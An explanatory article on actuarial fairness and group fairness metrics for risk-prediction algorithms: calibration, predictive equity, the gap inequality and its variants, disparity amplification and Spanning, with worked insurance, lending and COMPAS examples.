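# Actuarial fairness in risk prediction: comparing the predicted and the true risk gap between two groups

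## What actuarial fairness means

Actuarial fairness is the principle that people should pay for insurance according to the risk they bring to the insurer. Economists call a premium actuarially fair when it equals the expected cost of a person's claims. Insurers have also used the principle as a moral defence of charging some customers more than others. More recently, actuaries, philosophers and computer scientists have applied it to algorithms that predict other risks, such as a missed loan payment or a new offence, and extended it from individuals to groups. For two groups, the principle requires that the difference between their average predictions be no larger than the difference between their average true risks.

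Suppose that Ruth and Martin each want car insurance for a year. Either of them might cause one accident, which would cost $8,000. Ruth's chance of causing one is 5% and Martin's is 10%, so Ruth's expected claims are 0.05 × $8,000 = $400 and Martin's are $800. An actuarially fair insurer charges Ruth $400 and Martin $800. Baumann and Loi (2023), in *Fairness and Risk*, write the condition as

E(Yᵢ) = Dᵢ for every insured person i,

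where Yᵢ stands for the person's claims over the year, E(Yᵢ) for their expected value and Dᵢ for the premium. The formula leaves out the insurer's running costs and profit, which real premiums also have to cover.

### Risk, outcome and score

The $400 is Ruth's true risk, which is the expected value of her outcome. The outcome is what actually happens, which for Ruth is either $0 or $8,000. If the two drivers' accidents are independent, there is an 85.5% chance that neither driver claims anything. There is also a 4.5% chance that Ruth has an accident and Martin does not, in which case ranking them by that year's claims would put them in the wrong order.

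A score, written h, is an algorithm's prediction of one person's true risk. The insurer does not know that the true risks are 5% and 10%. It uses a model to estimate Ruth's risk from her age, car and address and the claims of past customers. If the model predicts $900 for Martin, the score overstates his true risk by $100, but a record of his driving that year could not reveal the error.

A group's average risk is easier to estimate than one person's risk. A group here means people who share a trait that could give rise to a complaint of discrimination, such as sex, race or nationality. A group's base rate (μ) is its average true risk; for a yes-or-no outcome, it is the share of the group with the outcome. Luck largely averages out over many people. Among 10,000 drivers with Ruth's 5% chance, an insurer should expect 500 accidents, and in about nineteen years out of twenty the average claim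 per driver will fall within $35 of $400. So the average outcome of a large group is a good estimate of its base rate if the records are right.

An estimate of one person's risk depends on which group she is counted in, a deeper difficulty that philosophers call the reference class problem. Suppose an insurer knows only that Ruth belongs to a population of 1,000 drivers who have 50 accidents in a typical year. Her expected claims are then $400. Now the insurer learns that 200 of these drivers are under 25 and have a 13% chance of an accident, while the other 800 have a 3% chance. If Ruth is 23, her expected claims rise to $1,040. Her car or her postcode might change the figure again. Baumann and Loi hold that each person has a well-defined true risk that nobody can measure. A sceptic could doubt that any single figure exists until somebody chooses the class. The group average does not depend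 on this choice, because the expected claims of the 1,000 drivers average $400 however finely the insurer divides them.

### Where the idea came from

The moral idea behind actuarial fairness predates the mathematics. In *What was fair in actuarial fairness?*, Heras, Pradier and Teira trace it to Aristotle's account of just exchange and to the sixteenth-century Dominican Domingo de Soto, who argued that partners in an uncertain venture should divide the proceeds in proportion to the risks they take. In 1657, Christiaan Huygens calculated that a gamble with equal chances of paying a or b is worth (a + b)/2.

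The Dutch statesman Jan de Witt applied this reasoning to public debt in 1671. Holland raised money by selling life annuities, which pay the buyer a fixed sum every year until death. De Witt argued that these annuities, then sold at fourteen times the yearly payment, gave buyers much better value than redeemable annuities at twenty-five times. To price a life annuity, he added up the payments a buyer could expect, discounted at 4% a year. He inferred the chances of death from an imaginary contract between two people in equal health, one aged 40 and one aged 58. Each promises the other a sum if they die within six months, 2,000 florins from the older and 3,000 from the younger. If that is an even bargain, the older person's chance of dying must be one and a half times the younger's. As Heras and colleagues point out, de Witt inferred the risk from a contract he took to be fair, rather than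 calculating a fair price from a measured risk.

Edmund Halley reversed this order in 1693 by arguing that prices should be based on the odds of dying. Using death records from the city of Breslau, he put the odds against dying within the year at 100 to 1 for a man of 20 and 38 to 1 for a man of 50. Later mortality tables gave conflicting figures. Heras and colleagues calculated annuity prices from the tables published up to the early nineteenth century. The highest price was 80% above the lowest for a six-year-old and 50% above it for a 50-year-old. The researchers conclude that belief in a single objectively fair price collapsed in that market. Part of the spread came from poor data and differences between populations. Better statistics can reduce that part, but they cannot be used to determine which class a buyer belongs to. In a later article, *A Contractarian Approach to Actuarial Fairness*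 (2024), Heras, Pradier and Teira defend a different standard, under which a price is fair if both parties agree to it while equally uncertain about the event.

The modern term may have come from the economist Kenneth Arrow, in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963). Arrow wrote that an insurer on an actuarially fair basis charges a person's expected medical costs and pays all the actual costs. Anyone who dislikes risk will accept this offer, and will even pay somewhat more than the expected costs. In practice the extra charge could be large. By Arrow's figures, expenses took 51.6% of premium income on individual American health policies in 1958, and 9.5% on group policies. Arrow's argument was about what buyers gain from insurance, and it used "fair" roughly as in "a fair bet".

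According to *How Fair Is Actuarial Fairness?* (Landes, 2015), insurers put forward actuarial fairness as the principle that premiums should match each policyholder's expected losses as closely as possible, so that people pay for the risk they bring to the pool. This is a claim about how insurers ought to behave. *Insurability and the HIV Epidemic* (Daniels, 1990) separates a descriptive sense of the term, in which an actuarially fair premium is an accurate one, from a moral sense, in which justice requires insurers to charge accurate premiums. The moral sense needs a further premise about which differences between people may work to their advantage, and Daniels rejects that premise for health insurance. According to *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (Ochigame, 2020), American insurers spread the phrase in its moral sense through campaigns and advertisements in the 1970s, when civil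 rights and feminist activists were attacking risk-based pricing as discriminatory.

### Sharing luck and subsidising risk

All insurance moves money from people who turn out lucky to people who turn out unlucky. If 1,000 drivers all have Ruth's risk and each pays $400, then in an average year 50 of them have accidents, which cost $400,000 in total. The other 950 drivers contribute $380,000 of that. Baumann and Loi call this chance solidarity. It is compatible with actuarial fairness because no driver paid more than their expected claims.

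Risk solidarity, by contrast, is a subsidy from lower-risk to higher-risk customers. If the insurer charges Ruth and Martin $600 each, total premiums still equal total expected claims, but Ruth pays $200 more than her expected claims and Martin $200 less. Ruth subsidises Martin every year, whether or not either has an accident. Insurers call this uniform pricing community rating. Income solidarity is a subsidy to people with low incomes, whatever their risk. Actuarial fairness rules out both subsidies, and Baumann and Loi limit their argument to private insurance in which nobody expects either.

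The reason for that restriction is partly economic. A rival can profitably offer Ruth a policy at $450, and the insurer who charges everyone $600 will be left with the Martins. Arrow described this in 1963. Blue Cross and similar American health plans tended to equalise premiums, which in effect redistributed income from people less prone to illness to people more prone to it. Arrow thought that such an arrangement would not last in a genuinely competitive market.

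Arrow also saw that the line between luck and risk depends on when the contract starts. A person who is healthy at 30 may be chronically ill at 50. If the contract starts at 50, a uniform premium is a subsidy from the healthy to the sick. If it starts at 30, before anyone knows who will fall ill, the same premium insures everyone against becoming a bad risk, which is chance solidarity over a longer period. The definition of actuarial fairness does not specify when to measure risk, so which transfers count as subsidies depends on the moment chosen.

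### From persons to groups, and from premiums to scores

Nobody can observe Ruth's true risk, so nobody can check directly whether her premium equals it. In *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), the actuaries Dolman and Semenovich proposed a group version, in which people with the same true risk should pay the same premium on average in every group. This test also requires knowing people's true risk, so they suggest using the insurer's best estimate instead. Baumann and Loi object that this makes the test uninformative. If the insurer prices by age and sex, and the tester then compares people of the same age and sex, everyone compared automatically pays the same premium.

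A usable test therefore has to start from recorded data. It can sort people by the score or premium they received and compare their average outcomes, or it can compare whole groups without sorting. Either test can reveal a departure from actuarial fairness, but neither can establish that every individual price is right. For example, suppose two groups each consist half of drivers like Ruth and half of drivers like Martin, and an insurer charges everybody $600. The average premium equals the average claim in both groups, so no comparison between them will reveal a problem, even though no driver pays his or her own expected claims.

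The same arithmetic applies outside insurance. If an outcome is coded as 1 when an event happens and 0 when it does not, its expected value is the probability of the event, so a 30% chance of default is a true risk in the same sense as $400 of expected claims. The methods spread to other fields early. Ochigame describes sociologists in Chicago proposing statistical prediction for parole decisions in Illinois in the 1920s and 1930s, credit bureaus widely adopting statistical scoring from the 1960s, and risk assessment spreading through American criminal justice from the 1980s. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, lists lending, insurance, pretrial detention and sentencing among the present uses of predictive models, along with an algorithm that identifies patients with high medical needs. In each of these fields, a person's treatment depends on a predicted risk,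 and members of a group with higher scores can ask whether their risk really is that much higher.

The analogy with insurance has limits. Martin pays $800 for cover worth $800, and the old argument from just exchange depends on that equality. A defendant whom a judge detains because of a high score receives nothing in return, and there is no pool to share the losses from bad luck. Only the narrower demand that a prediction should not overstate the risk still applies.

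### Terms for comparing groups

The table shows invented counts for an algorithm that gives everyone in two groups of 100 people a score of either 0.2 (a low rating) or 0.6 (a high rating) for the probability of some event.

| | Score 0.2 | Score 0.6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: people | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Group A: people with the outcome | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Group B: people | 80 | 20 | 100 |
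| Group B: people with the outcome | 16 | 12 | 28 |

Calibration within groups means that, in each group, the average outcome among members with a given score equals that score. The table satisfies this because 10 of 50 and 16 of 80 are both 20%, and 30 of 50 and 12 of 20 are both 60%.

Predictive equity means that people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group, even if that average differs from the score. If a calibrated algorithm reported 0.3 and 0.7 in place of 0.2 and 0.6, it would still satisfy predictive equity but would no longer be calibrated. Other writers call this property sufficiency, predictive parity or, confusingly, just calibration.

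Global calibration means that among all people with a given score, regardless of group, the average outcome equals the score. This can hide a difference between the groups. If 14 of the 50 low-rated people in A and 12 of the 80 in B had the outcome, the overall rate would still be 26 of 130, or 20%, but the true rates would be 28% for A and 15% for B.

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who had a high rating. It is 20 of 60 (33%) in group A and 8 of 72 (11%) in group B. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome who had a low rating. It is 10 of 40 (25%) in A and 16 of 28 (57%) in B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* divides the number of false positives by the number of people with a high rating. This is a different quantity from the false positive rate above, and on these counts it is 40% in both groups.

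Much of the current debate began with a dispute over two of these measures. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Dolman and Semenovich report that 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend had been rated higher risk, against 23% of the white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, answered that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at effectively the same rate, which is a claim of predictive equity. COMPAS scores are points on a scale up to 10, not probabilities, so an average outcome cannot equal the score, and calibration within groups does not apply until each point is assigned a probability.

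## The inequality and its variants

Suppose a bank uses an algorithm to predict which borrowers will default. In group A, 30% of borrowers default and the average predicted risk is 36%. In group B, 20% default and the average predicted risk is 22%. The predicted gap is therefore 14 percentage points, and the true gap is 10.

The gap inequality requires the predicted gap to be no larger than the true gap. Write E_A(h) for group A's average score and μ_A for its base rate, with the same notation for B. The requirement is then

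E_A(h) − E_B(h) ≤ μ_A − μ_B.

The bank's algorithm fails by 4 points.

Looking at each group separately gives the same figure. Group A's mean error is 36 − 30 = 6 points, group B's is 22 − 20 = 2 points, and the difference between them is 4. Simple algebra explains the match. Subtract the true gap from the predicted gap and regroup the four terms:

[E_A(h) − E_B(h)] − [μ_A − μ_B] = [E_A(h) − μ_A] − [E_B(h) − μ_B] = e_A − e_B.

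The inequality holds exactly when A's mean error is no larger than B's. This is true regardless of the sizes of the groups, how the algorithm works, or whether the outcome is a default or the dollar amount of a claim.

*An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the direction of the two errors matters as well as their size. Average scores of 32% and 18% are each off by only 2 points, but the predicted gap is again 14 points because the algorithm overstates A's risk and understates B's. Average scores of 50% and 40% are each off by 20 points, but the inequality holds because it compares the gaps between groups, not the accuracy of the scores. The bank could satisfy it either by lowering A's average score to 32% or by raising B's to 26%, though raising B's would help nobody in group A.

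As with the uniform $600 premium, group averages don't show what happens inside a group. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, imagines an accurate algorithm that predicts mortgage defaults, then swaps the scores of a well-qualified and a badly qualified applicant from the same group, which leaves the group's average unchanged. Yeom and Tschantz (2021), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, give a more extreme case. Half the members of each group have the outcome, and the algorithm predicts it correctly for everyone in one group and wrongly for everyone in the other. Half of each group therefore gets a positive prediction, so the predicted gap and the true gap are both zero.

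### Five versions of the requirement

Researchers have proposed several close variants of the inequality. They differ in whether they allow the predicted gap to be too small, how they treat its direction, and whether they use differences or ratios.

- Signed inequality, the version above: E_A(h) − E_B(h) ≤ μ_A − μ_B
- Absolute inequality: |E_A(h) − E_B(h)| ≤ |μ_A − μ_B|
- Equality: E_A(h) − E_B(h) = μ_A − μ_B
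- Ratio inequality: E_A(h) / E_B(h) ≤ μ_A / μ_B
- Ratio equality: E_A(h) / μ_A = E_B(h) / μ_B

The table applies the inequality and its variants to six invented algorithms. In every case, the base rate is 30% for group A and 20% for group B, so the true gap is 10 percentage points and A's true risk is 1.5 times B's.

| Average scores, A and B | Predicted gap | Signed inequality | Absolute inequality | Equality | Ratio inequality | Ratio equality |
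|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% and 22% (the bank's algorithm) | 14 | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| 25% and 25% (one score for everyone) | 0 | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| 20% and 30% (base rates swapped) | −10 | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| 15% and 35% (order reversed, wider gap) | −20 | passes | fails | fails | passes | fails |
| 40% and 30% (10 points added) | 10 | passes | passes | passes | passes | fails |
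| 42% and 28% (base rates times 1.4) | 14 | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |

### Equality and the one-sided inequality

Base rate tracking, which the philosopher Benjamin Eva introduced in 2022, requires the predicted gap to equal the true gap. The two gaps differ by the difference between the groups' mean errors, so they are equal exactly when both groups have the same mean error. Calibration within groups guarantees this because it makes each mean error zero. Eva later split base rate tracking into two conditions. The gap inequality forbids a predicted gap greater than the true gap, and the other condition forbids a smaller one.

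The idea of comparing average errors is older than the name "base rate tracking". In 1968 the psychologist T. Anne Cleary called a test biased for members of a group if its predictions were consistently too high or too low for them. By that standard, a consistent error for one group is bias even when the other group has the same error. In 2013 the computer scientist Toon Calders and colleagues, working on linear regression, proposed "balanced residuals", which requires the average of outcome minus prediction to be the same in two groups. A group's average residual is its mean error with the sign reversed, so this is the same condition as base rate tracking.

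A constant score satisfies the inequality but not the equality. If the bank gives every borrower a score of 25%, the predicted gap is zero and the inequality holds. The mean errors are −5 points for A and +5 for B, so the equality fails by 10 points. The insurance equivalent is community rating, which the inequality permits but actuarial fairness between individuals rules out. The inequality therefore keeps only half of the insurers' principle. It gives the higher-risk group grounds to object when an algorithm exaggerates its risk relative to the other group's, but gives the lower-risk group none when the scores fail to reflect its lower risk. Eva thinks the missing half, a requirement not to understate the gap, is just as well motivated.

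The signed inequality is one-sided, so the result depends on which group comes first. It requires e_A ≤ e_B if A comes first and e_B ≤ e_A if B does, and requiring both would restore the equality. Letting A be the group with the higher base rate fixes the order unless the base rates are the same. In that case there is no reason to put either group first, and the only even-handed reading is that the average scores must be equal too. With three or more groups, the inequality must hold for every pair, so a group with a higher base rate cannot have a larger mean error than a group with a lower one.

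The absolute inequality compares the sizes of the gaps but not their directions. In the example, the predicted gap can lie anywhere between −10 and +10 points, so A's mean error can be up to 20 points below B's but not above it. In general, e_A can fall below e_B by as much as twice the true gap. An algorithm that swaps the two base rates, predicting 20% for A and 30% for B, therefore satisfies the inequality, because the predicted gap has the right size even though the order of the groups is wrong. The signed and absolute versions disagree only when the reversed gap exceeds 10 points, as with scores of 15% for A and 35% for B.

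Eva's own derivation leads to the absolute version. It starts from a rule for individuals that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012: the distance between two people's scores must not exceed the distance between the people themselves, D(h(x), h(y)) ≤ d(x, y). Applying that rule requires a measure of how different two borrowers are for the purpose of predicting default, and Eva argues that nobody has a principled way to construct one. For two groups, the difference between their base rates is an obvious measure. The gap inequality puts that difference on the right of the rule and the difference between average scores on the left. Because distances are never negative, the rule constrains only the sizes of the two gaps.

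### Disparity amplification

Yeom and Tschantz reached a similar requirement by starting from discrimination law, where a difference between groups in the rate of favourable decisions can count as evidence of discrimination unless the decision-maker can justify it. They propose that an equally large difference in the attribute worth predicting can justify the difference in decisions. They use the term "disparity amplification" for a model whose outputs differ between the groups by more than that attribute does.

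They measure both differences by total variation distance. To calculate it, take each possible output, find the share of each group that receives it, and add up the absolute differences between the shares. Half of that sum is the distance:

d(A, B) = ½ Σ |P_A(y) − P_B(y)|, summed over every output y.

For a yes-or-no output, the total variation distance equals the absolute difference between the two groups' rates of "yes", so a ban on disparity amplification is the same as the absolute inequality. For scores, the two conditions can differ. In the earlier table of low and high ratings, 50% of group A and 20% of group B had a score of 0.6, and everyone else had 0.2. The total variation distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, or 30 points, while the outcome rates, 40% and 28%, differ by only 12 points. By this measure the algorithm amplifies the disparity, even though it is calibrated within groups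 and its average scores also differ by 12 points.

The discrepancy arises because total variation distance does not depend on how far apart two scores are. It would still be 30 points if the algorithm's two scores were 0.39 and 0.41. The difference between two average scores can never exceed this distance, since scores lie between 0 and 1. So for a yes-or-no outcome, every algorithm that avoids disparity amplification also satisfies the absolute inequality, but many algorithms that satisfy the inequality still show disparity amplification.

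Numerical attributes, such as the cost of a person's claims, need a different measure. For yes-or-no decisions, Yeom and Tschantz limit the difference between the groups' decision rates to the distance between their attributes, multiplied by the fastest rate at which the decision responds to the attribute. They use the earthmover distance, which is the average amount by which one group's values would have to shift to match the other's. Suppose an insurer's chance of refusing a customer rises by at most 1 percentage point for every extra $100 of claims, and the distance between the groups is $400. The refusal rates may then differ by at most 4 points. This measure also fixes a flaw in the first definition, under which a model could pass without using the relevant attribute at all, as long as the groups differed enough in it.

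The right-hand side of Yeom and Tschantz's comparison uses the construct, their term for the attribute that truly matters for the decision, rather than the recorded outcome. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but its data show only whether the police arrested the defendant again. A university wants its students to succeed, and records whether they graduate within six years. The gap inequality likewise concerns true risk, so a base rate calculated from arrests can stand in for the rate of reoffending only if arrests reflect offences equally well in both groups. Since the construct is usually unobservable, Yeom and Tschantz do not expect anyone to test directly for disparity amplification. They offer a substitute test that multiplies the recorded difference by α, the fraction of that difference the user believes to be real. If the recorded gap is 10 points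 and α is 0.5, the outputs may differ by no more than 5 points.

### Allowing a margin

Real predictions almost never produce two exactly equal numbers, so most studies of algorithmic fairness relax an equality by allowing some slack. For the gap inequality, a tolerance δ gives

E_A(h) − E_B(h) ≤ μ_A − μ_B + δ.

The bank's algorithm passes with a tolerance of 5 points but fails with a tolerance of 3. *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness* (Stewart 2024) defines the corresponding version of the equality, which allows the two mean errors to differ by at most ε in either direction. A constant score of 25% satisfies that version only if ε is at least 10 points, but it satisfies the inequality with no tolerance.

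Even an equality that allows a margin of ε is extremely demanding if it must hold for every possible way of dividing the population. Stewart proves that every score must then lie within ε of the person's actual outcome, provided that some people have the outcome and some do not. The proof uses groups of one. Suppose Ana defaults on her loan and Ben repays his, so their outcomes are 1 and 0. Ana's error is her score minus 1, which cannot be positive, and Ben's is his score, which cannot be negative. These errors can be within ε of each other only if each is within ε of zero. The same argument works for every other borrower. With a margin of 5 points, the bank would have to score every defaulter at 95% or more and everyone else at 5% or less.

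Stewart treats individual outcomes as fixed facts. The requirement is weaker if Ana's and Ben's true risks replace their outcomes, because the algorithm must then misjudge everyone's true risk by about the same amount. In either form, the equality is a usable test only for a limited list of groups. The gap inequality is much easier to satisfy across many groups because it is one-sided. A constant score satisfies it however the population is divided, since the predicted gap is always zero.

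### Differences and ratios

A tolerance of 5 points is much stricter, relative to the true gap, when the base rates are 30% and 20% than when they are 0.2% and 0.1%. Suppose the average scores in the second case are 0.8% and 0.2%. The predicted gap exceeds the true gap by only half a point, but the algorithm predicts that A's risk is four times B's when it is actually twice B's.

*Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier and colleagues, 2024) examines whether to use differences or ratios when comparing a rate, such as the false positive rate, across two groups. Rates of 2% and 1% differ by only one percentage point, but members of one group are twice as likely to suffer the error. The paper recommends ratios unless there is a reason to prefer differences in a particular application. The researchers also asked five teams that had published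 papers using one of the two methods why they chose it, and all five had used differences because earlier papers did.

For the measures that Yeh and colleagues examined, the choice between difference and ratio matters only when the two rates are unequal, since equal rates have a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1. The choice matters more for base rate tracking, because the difference and ratio equalities can disagree even when one of them holds exactly. Stewart and colleagues give an example with two groups of three people. The base rates are 2/3 and 1/3, and the algorithm gives everyone in the first group a score of 5/6 and everyone in the second a score of 1/2. The mean error is 1/6 in both groups, so the equality holds by difference, but it fails by ratio because 5/6 is 1.25 times 2/3 and 1/2 is 1.5 times 1/3. The case still passes the ratio inequality, since the ratio of predicted risks,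 5 to 3, is smaller than the ratio of true risks, 2 to 1.

Adding the same amount to every score preserves the difference between the groups' averages, and multiplying every score by the same positive factor preserves their ratio. If the base rates are unequal and neither is zero, an algorithm can preserve both only by getting each group's average exactly right. Under the difference form, the groups share the same mean error, c. The ratio form then requires (μ_A + c) / μ_A = (μ_B + c) / μ_B, which simplifies to c / μ_A = c / μ_B. Since the base rates are unequal, c must be zero.

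Eva leaves open whether to prefer the difference or the ratio form, and *Reevaluating COMPAS* measures that tool's departure from base rate tracking in four ways. Stewart gives a reason to favour differences. An algorithm that gave everybody a score of zero would satisfy the ratio equality for every grouping, because zero divided by any positive base rate is zero. It would fail the difference equality wherever base rates differed. This counts against the ratio equality as a complete account of fairness, though Stewart does not regard it as decisive. For the inequality, the more practical consideration is how each point of score affects the person who receives it. If people pay in proportion to their scores, as in insurance, the difference between two average scores translates into an amount of money. For rare events, a small difference can conceal a large relative exaggeration, so the ratio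 is worth reporting as well.

### Comparing people of equal true risk

Dolman and Semenovich call their group test, which compares people of equal true risk, actuarial group fairness. If d is the premium or other decision and r a level of true risk, the test requires

E(d | true risk r, group A) = E(d | true risk r, group B) for every r.

If everyone's true risk were either 0 or 1, comparing people of equal risk would mean comparing people with the same outcome, and the condition would become equalised odds. For continuous risks, Dolman and Semenovich suggest sorting people into bands of true risk and allowing a tolerance. With bands of $100 and a tolerance of $20, the two groups' average premiums would have to differ by less than $20 among customers whose true risk lay between $400 and $500.

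Actuarial group fairness neither implies the gap inequality nor follows from it. Suppose that each of the bank's borrowers has a true risk of either 10% or 40%, and that the riskier borrowers make up two thirds of group A and one third of group B. The base rates are again 30% and 20%. An algorithm that multiplied everybody's true risk by 1.4 would give scores of 14% and 56% regardless of group, so it would satisfy actuarial group fairness. But the average scores would be 42% for A and 28% for B. The predicted gap would be 14 points and the true gap 10, so the gap inequality would fail by 4 points. This happens because the algorithm overstates the risk of the riskier borrowers by 16 points and that of the others by 4, and A has more of the riskier borrowers.

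Suppose instead that the algorithm scores everyone in group A correctly and gives everyone in group B a score of 20%. The average scores match the base rates, so both the inequality and the equality hold. But a borrower with a true risk of 10% gets a score of 10% in group A and 20% in group B.

The phrase "actuarial fairness" names several requirements, including Arrow's expected-cost premium, actuarial group fairness and the gap inequality. Dolman and Semenovich also report a looser and more common use than Arrow's, in which the price need only be a function of the insurer's best estimate of the risk, normally an increasing one. From here on, actuarial fairness between groups means the signed gap inequality unless stated otherwise.

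The choice matters even when an insurer estimates every risk perfectly. Suppose group A consists of drivers like Martin, group B consists of drivers like Ruth, and the insurer adds 20% to every premium for its expenses. Martin pays $960 and Ruth $480, so the price difference is $480, although the true difference in risk is $400. These premiums are actuarially fair in the looser sense but violate the gap inequality. A flat charge of $120 per driver would bring in the same total from one Martin and one Ruth and leave the difference at $400. A test of whether the insurer exaggerates the difference in risk should therefore use its predicted claims, before any charge for expenses or profit.

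## Calibration and the gap between groups

An algorithm that is calibrated within two groups always predicts the gap between them correctly. The invented table of low and high ratings shows why. In group A, half the people have a score of 0.2 and half have 0.6, so the average score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40. Because the scores are calibrated, 20% of the first half and 60% of the second half have the outcome, so the base rate is also 0.40. In group B, the average score and the base rate are both 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28. The predicted gap and the true gap are therefore both 12 percentage points.

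The general proof follows the same steps. P_A(p) is the share of group A with score p, and r_A(p) is the average outcome among those people.

1. The base rate is the average of these average outcomes, weighted by the share of people at each score: μ_A = Σ P_A(p) × r_A(p).
2. Calibration within groups means that r_A(p) = p at every score, so μ_A = Σ P_A(p) × p.
3. The right-hand side is now A's average score, E_A(h), so e_A = E_A(h) − μ_A = 0.
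4. The same steps give e_B = 0. The mean errors are equal, and therefore so are the gaps.

Stewart and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no outcomes, but no step of the proof requires such outcomes, so the result also holds for the cost of claims. The ratio equality follows too, because each group's average score divided by its base rate is 1. Eva found in 2022 that calibration and base rate tracking were logically independent. Stewart and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict their result, because what Eva called "weak calibration" was predictive equity.

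No real algorithm is perfectly calibrated. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) defines as the absolute difference between the score and the average outcome at each score, averaged over everyone. A group's mean error is the average of the same differences with their signs kept, so it can't be larger than the group's calibration error. If the calibration error is 3 points in each group, the predicted gap is within 6 points of the true gap.

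### Predictive equity is not enough

Suppose an algorithm gives everyone a score of either 0.2 or 0.8. In both groups, 40% of people with the low score and 60% of people with the high score have the outcome. Predictive equity holds because people with the same score have the same average outcome in either group. But 75% of group A has the high score, compared with 25% of group B.

| | Average score | Base rate | Mean error |
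|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% | 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 55% | +10 points |
| Group B | 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 35% | 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 45% | −10 points |

The predicted gap is 30 points and the true gap is 10. The scores are too extreme: the high one overstates risk by 20 points and the low one understates it by 20. Most of A gets the overstatement and most of B gets the understatement. If r(p) is the average outcome that both groups share at score p, then

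e_A − e_B = Σ [p − r(p)] × [P_A(p) − P_B(p)].

A score distorts the gap only if it is wrong and one group receives it more often than the other. The distortion can also make the predicted gap smaller than the true gap. If the two scores were 0.45 and 0.55, with the same outcomes as before, the predicted gap would be 5 points, so the inequality would hold but the equality would still fail. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart 2024) gives a similar example with five people, in which predictive equity holds but the predicted gap is less than 1 point and the true gap is nearly 17.

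Stewart (2022) observes in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment* that predictive equity permits uniform overconfidence. If only half of the people with a score of 0.8 reoffend, whatever their race, the algorithm treats the races alike at that score, but everyone who receives it may still have a complaint. In the example above, group A has a further complaint, because inflating high scores by the same amount for everyone still has a greater effect on whichever group has more high scorers.

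Relabeling the scores fixes this. Replacing 0.2 with 0.4 and 0.8 with 0.6 calibrates the algorithm within groups without changing anyone's place in the ranking. In general, predictive equity and global calibration together give calibration within groups. Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin (2026) prove this for insurance claims in *Balance and Fairness Through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*. The result holds because the average outcome among all people with score p is a weighted average of the two groups' averages at that score. Predictive equity makes those two averages equal, so each equals the overall average, which is p by global calibration.

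This matters for COMPAS, which *Reevaluating COMPAS* describes as satisfying predictive equity. The predicted gap depends on how an analyst converts COMPAS scores into probabilities. If predictive equity held exactly and the analyst converted each score to the reoffending rate observed at that score, the predicted gap would necessarily equal the true gap.

### When the averages match over the whole population

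Global calibration does not guarantee that the predicted gap is correct. In the earlier example, 14 of the 50 low-rated people in A and 12 of the 80 in B had the outcome. With the high-rated people unchanged, the base rates become 44% and 24%, while the average scores stay at 40% and 28%. The true gap is 20 points and the predicted gap is 12, so the inequality holds. If the numbers were instead 6 of 50 and 20 of 80, the total would still be 26 of 130, or 20%, but the base rates would be 36% and 32%. The predicted gap of 12 points would then be three times the true gap of 4.

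Global calibration does guarantee that the average score over everyone equals the average outcome, by the four steps above applied to the whole population. An insurer whose predicted claims add up to its expected claims meets this weaker condition even if its individual scores are badly calibrated. If w is group A's share of the population, the condition is

w × e_A + (1 − w) × e_B = 0.

Under this condition, base rate tracking implies that both mean errors are zero. If e_A and e_B are equal, their weighted average has the same value, which the condition requires to be zero.

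If average predicted and true risk match overall, the gap inequality holds exactly when the algorithm does not overstate the risk of the higher-risk group. The inequality requires e_A to be no larger than e_B. Since their weighted average is zero, e_A must then be zero or negative. Conversely, if e_A is zero or negative, e_B must be zero or positive, so the inequality holds. With three or more groups, the inequality still rules out overstating risk for the group with the highest base rate and understating it for the group with the lowest, but a group in the middle may have an error in either direction.

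The bank's algorithm from the previous section overstates group A's risk by 6 points and group B's by 2. If the groups are the same size, the bank can correct the overall average by subtracting 4 points from every score. The scores then overstate A's risk by 2 points and understate B's by 2, and the predicted gap is still 14 points.

Predictions that are right on average across all borrowers can still be far off for a small group. If A makes up 10% of the borrowers, the bank can overstate A's risk by 9 percentage points and still get the overall average right by understating B's by 1 point. The predicted gap is then 10 points too wide.

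### Equal overstatement and Spanning

Equal mean errors do not imply calibration. In the six-person example from Stewart and colleagues, the algorithm satisfied base rate tracking although it overstated both groups' risk. Comparing the average score with the outcome rate across all six people would reveal this shared error, since the average score is 2/3 and only half of them have the outcome.

Nielsen and Stewart propose a condition that detects this error inside each group. Spanning requires a group's base rate to lie somewhere between the lowest and the highest score in the group:

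min h ≤ μ ≤ max h.

In the six-person example, everyone in the first group has a score of 5/6 but the group's base rate is 2/3, so Spanning fails. Calibration within groups implies Spanning because it makes a group's base rate equal to its average score, which lies between its lowest and highest scores. Nielsen and Stewart show that calibration implies base rate tracking, predictive equity and Spanning, and that none of these three implies another.

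Spanning doesn't imply the gap inequality either. The bank's algorithm would satisfy spanning as long as one borrower in A had a score of 30% or less and one in B had a score of 20% or less, but the predicted gap would still be 4 points too wide. Spanning is attractive because, unlike calibration and base rate tracking, it can hold alongside equalised odds when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect.

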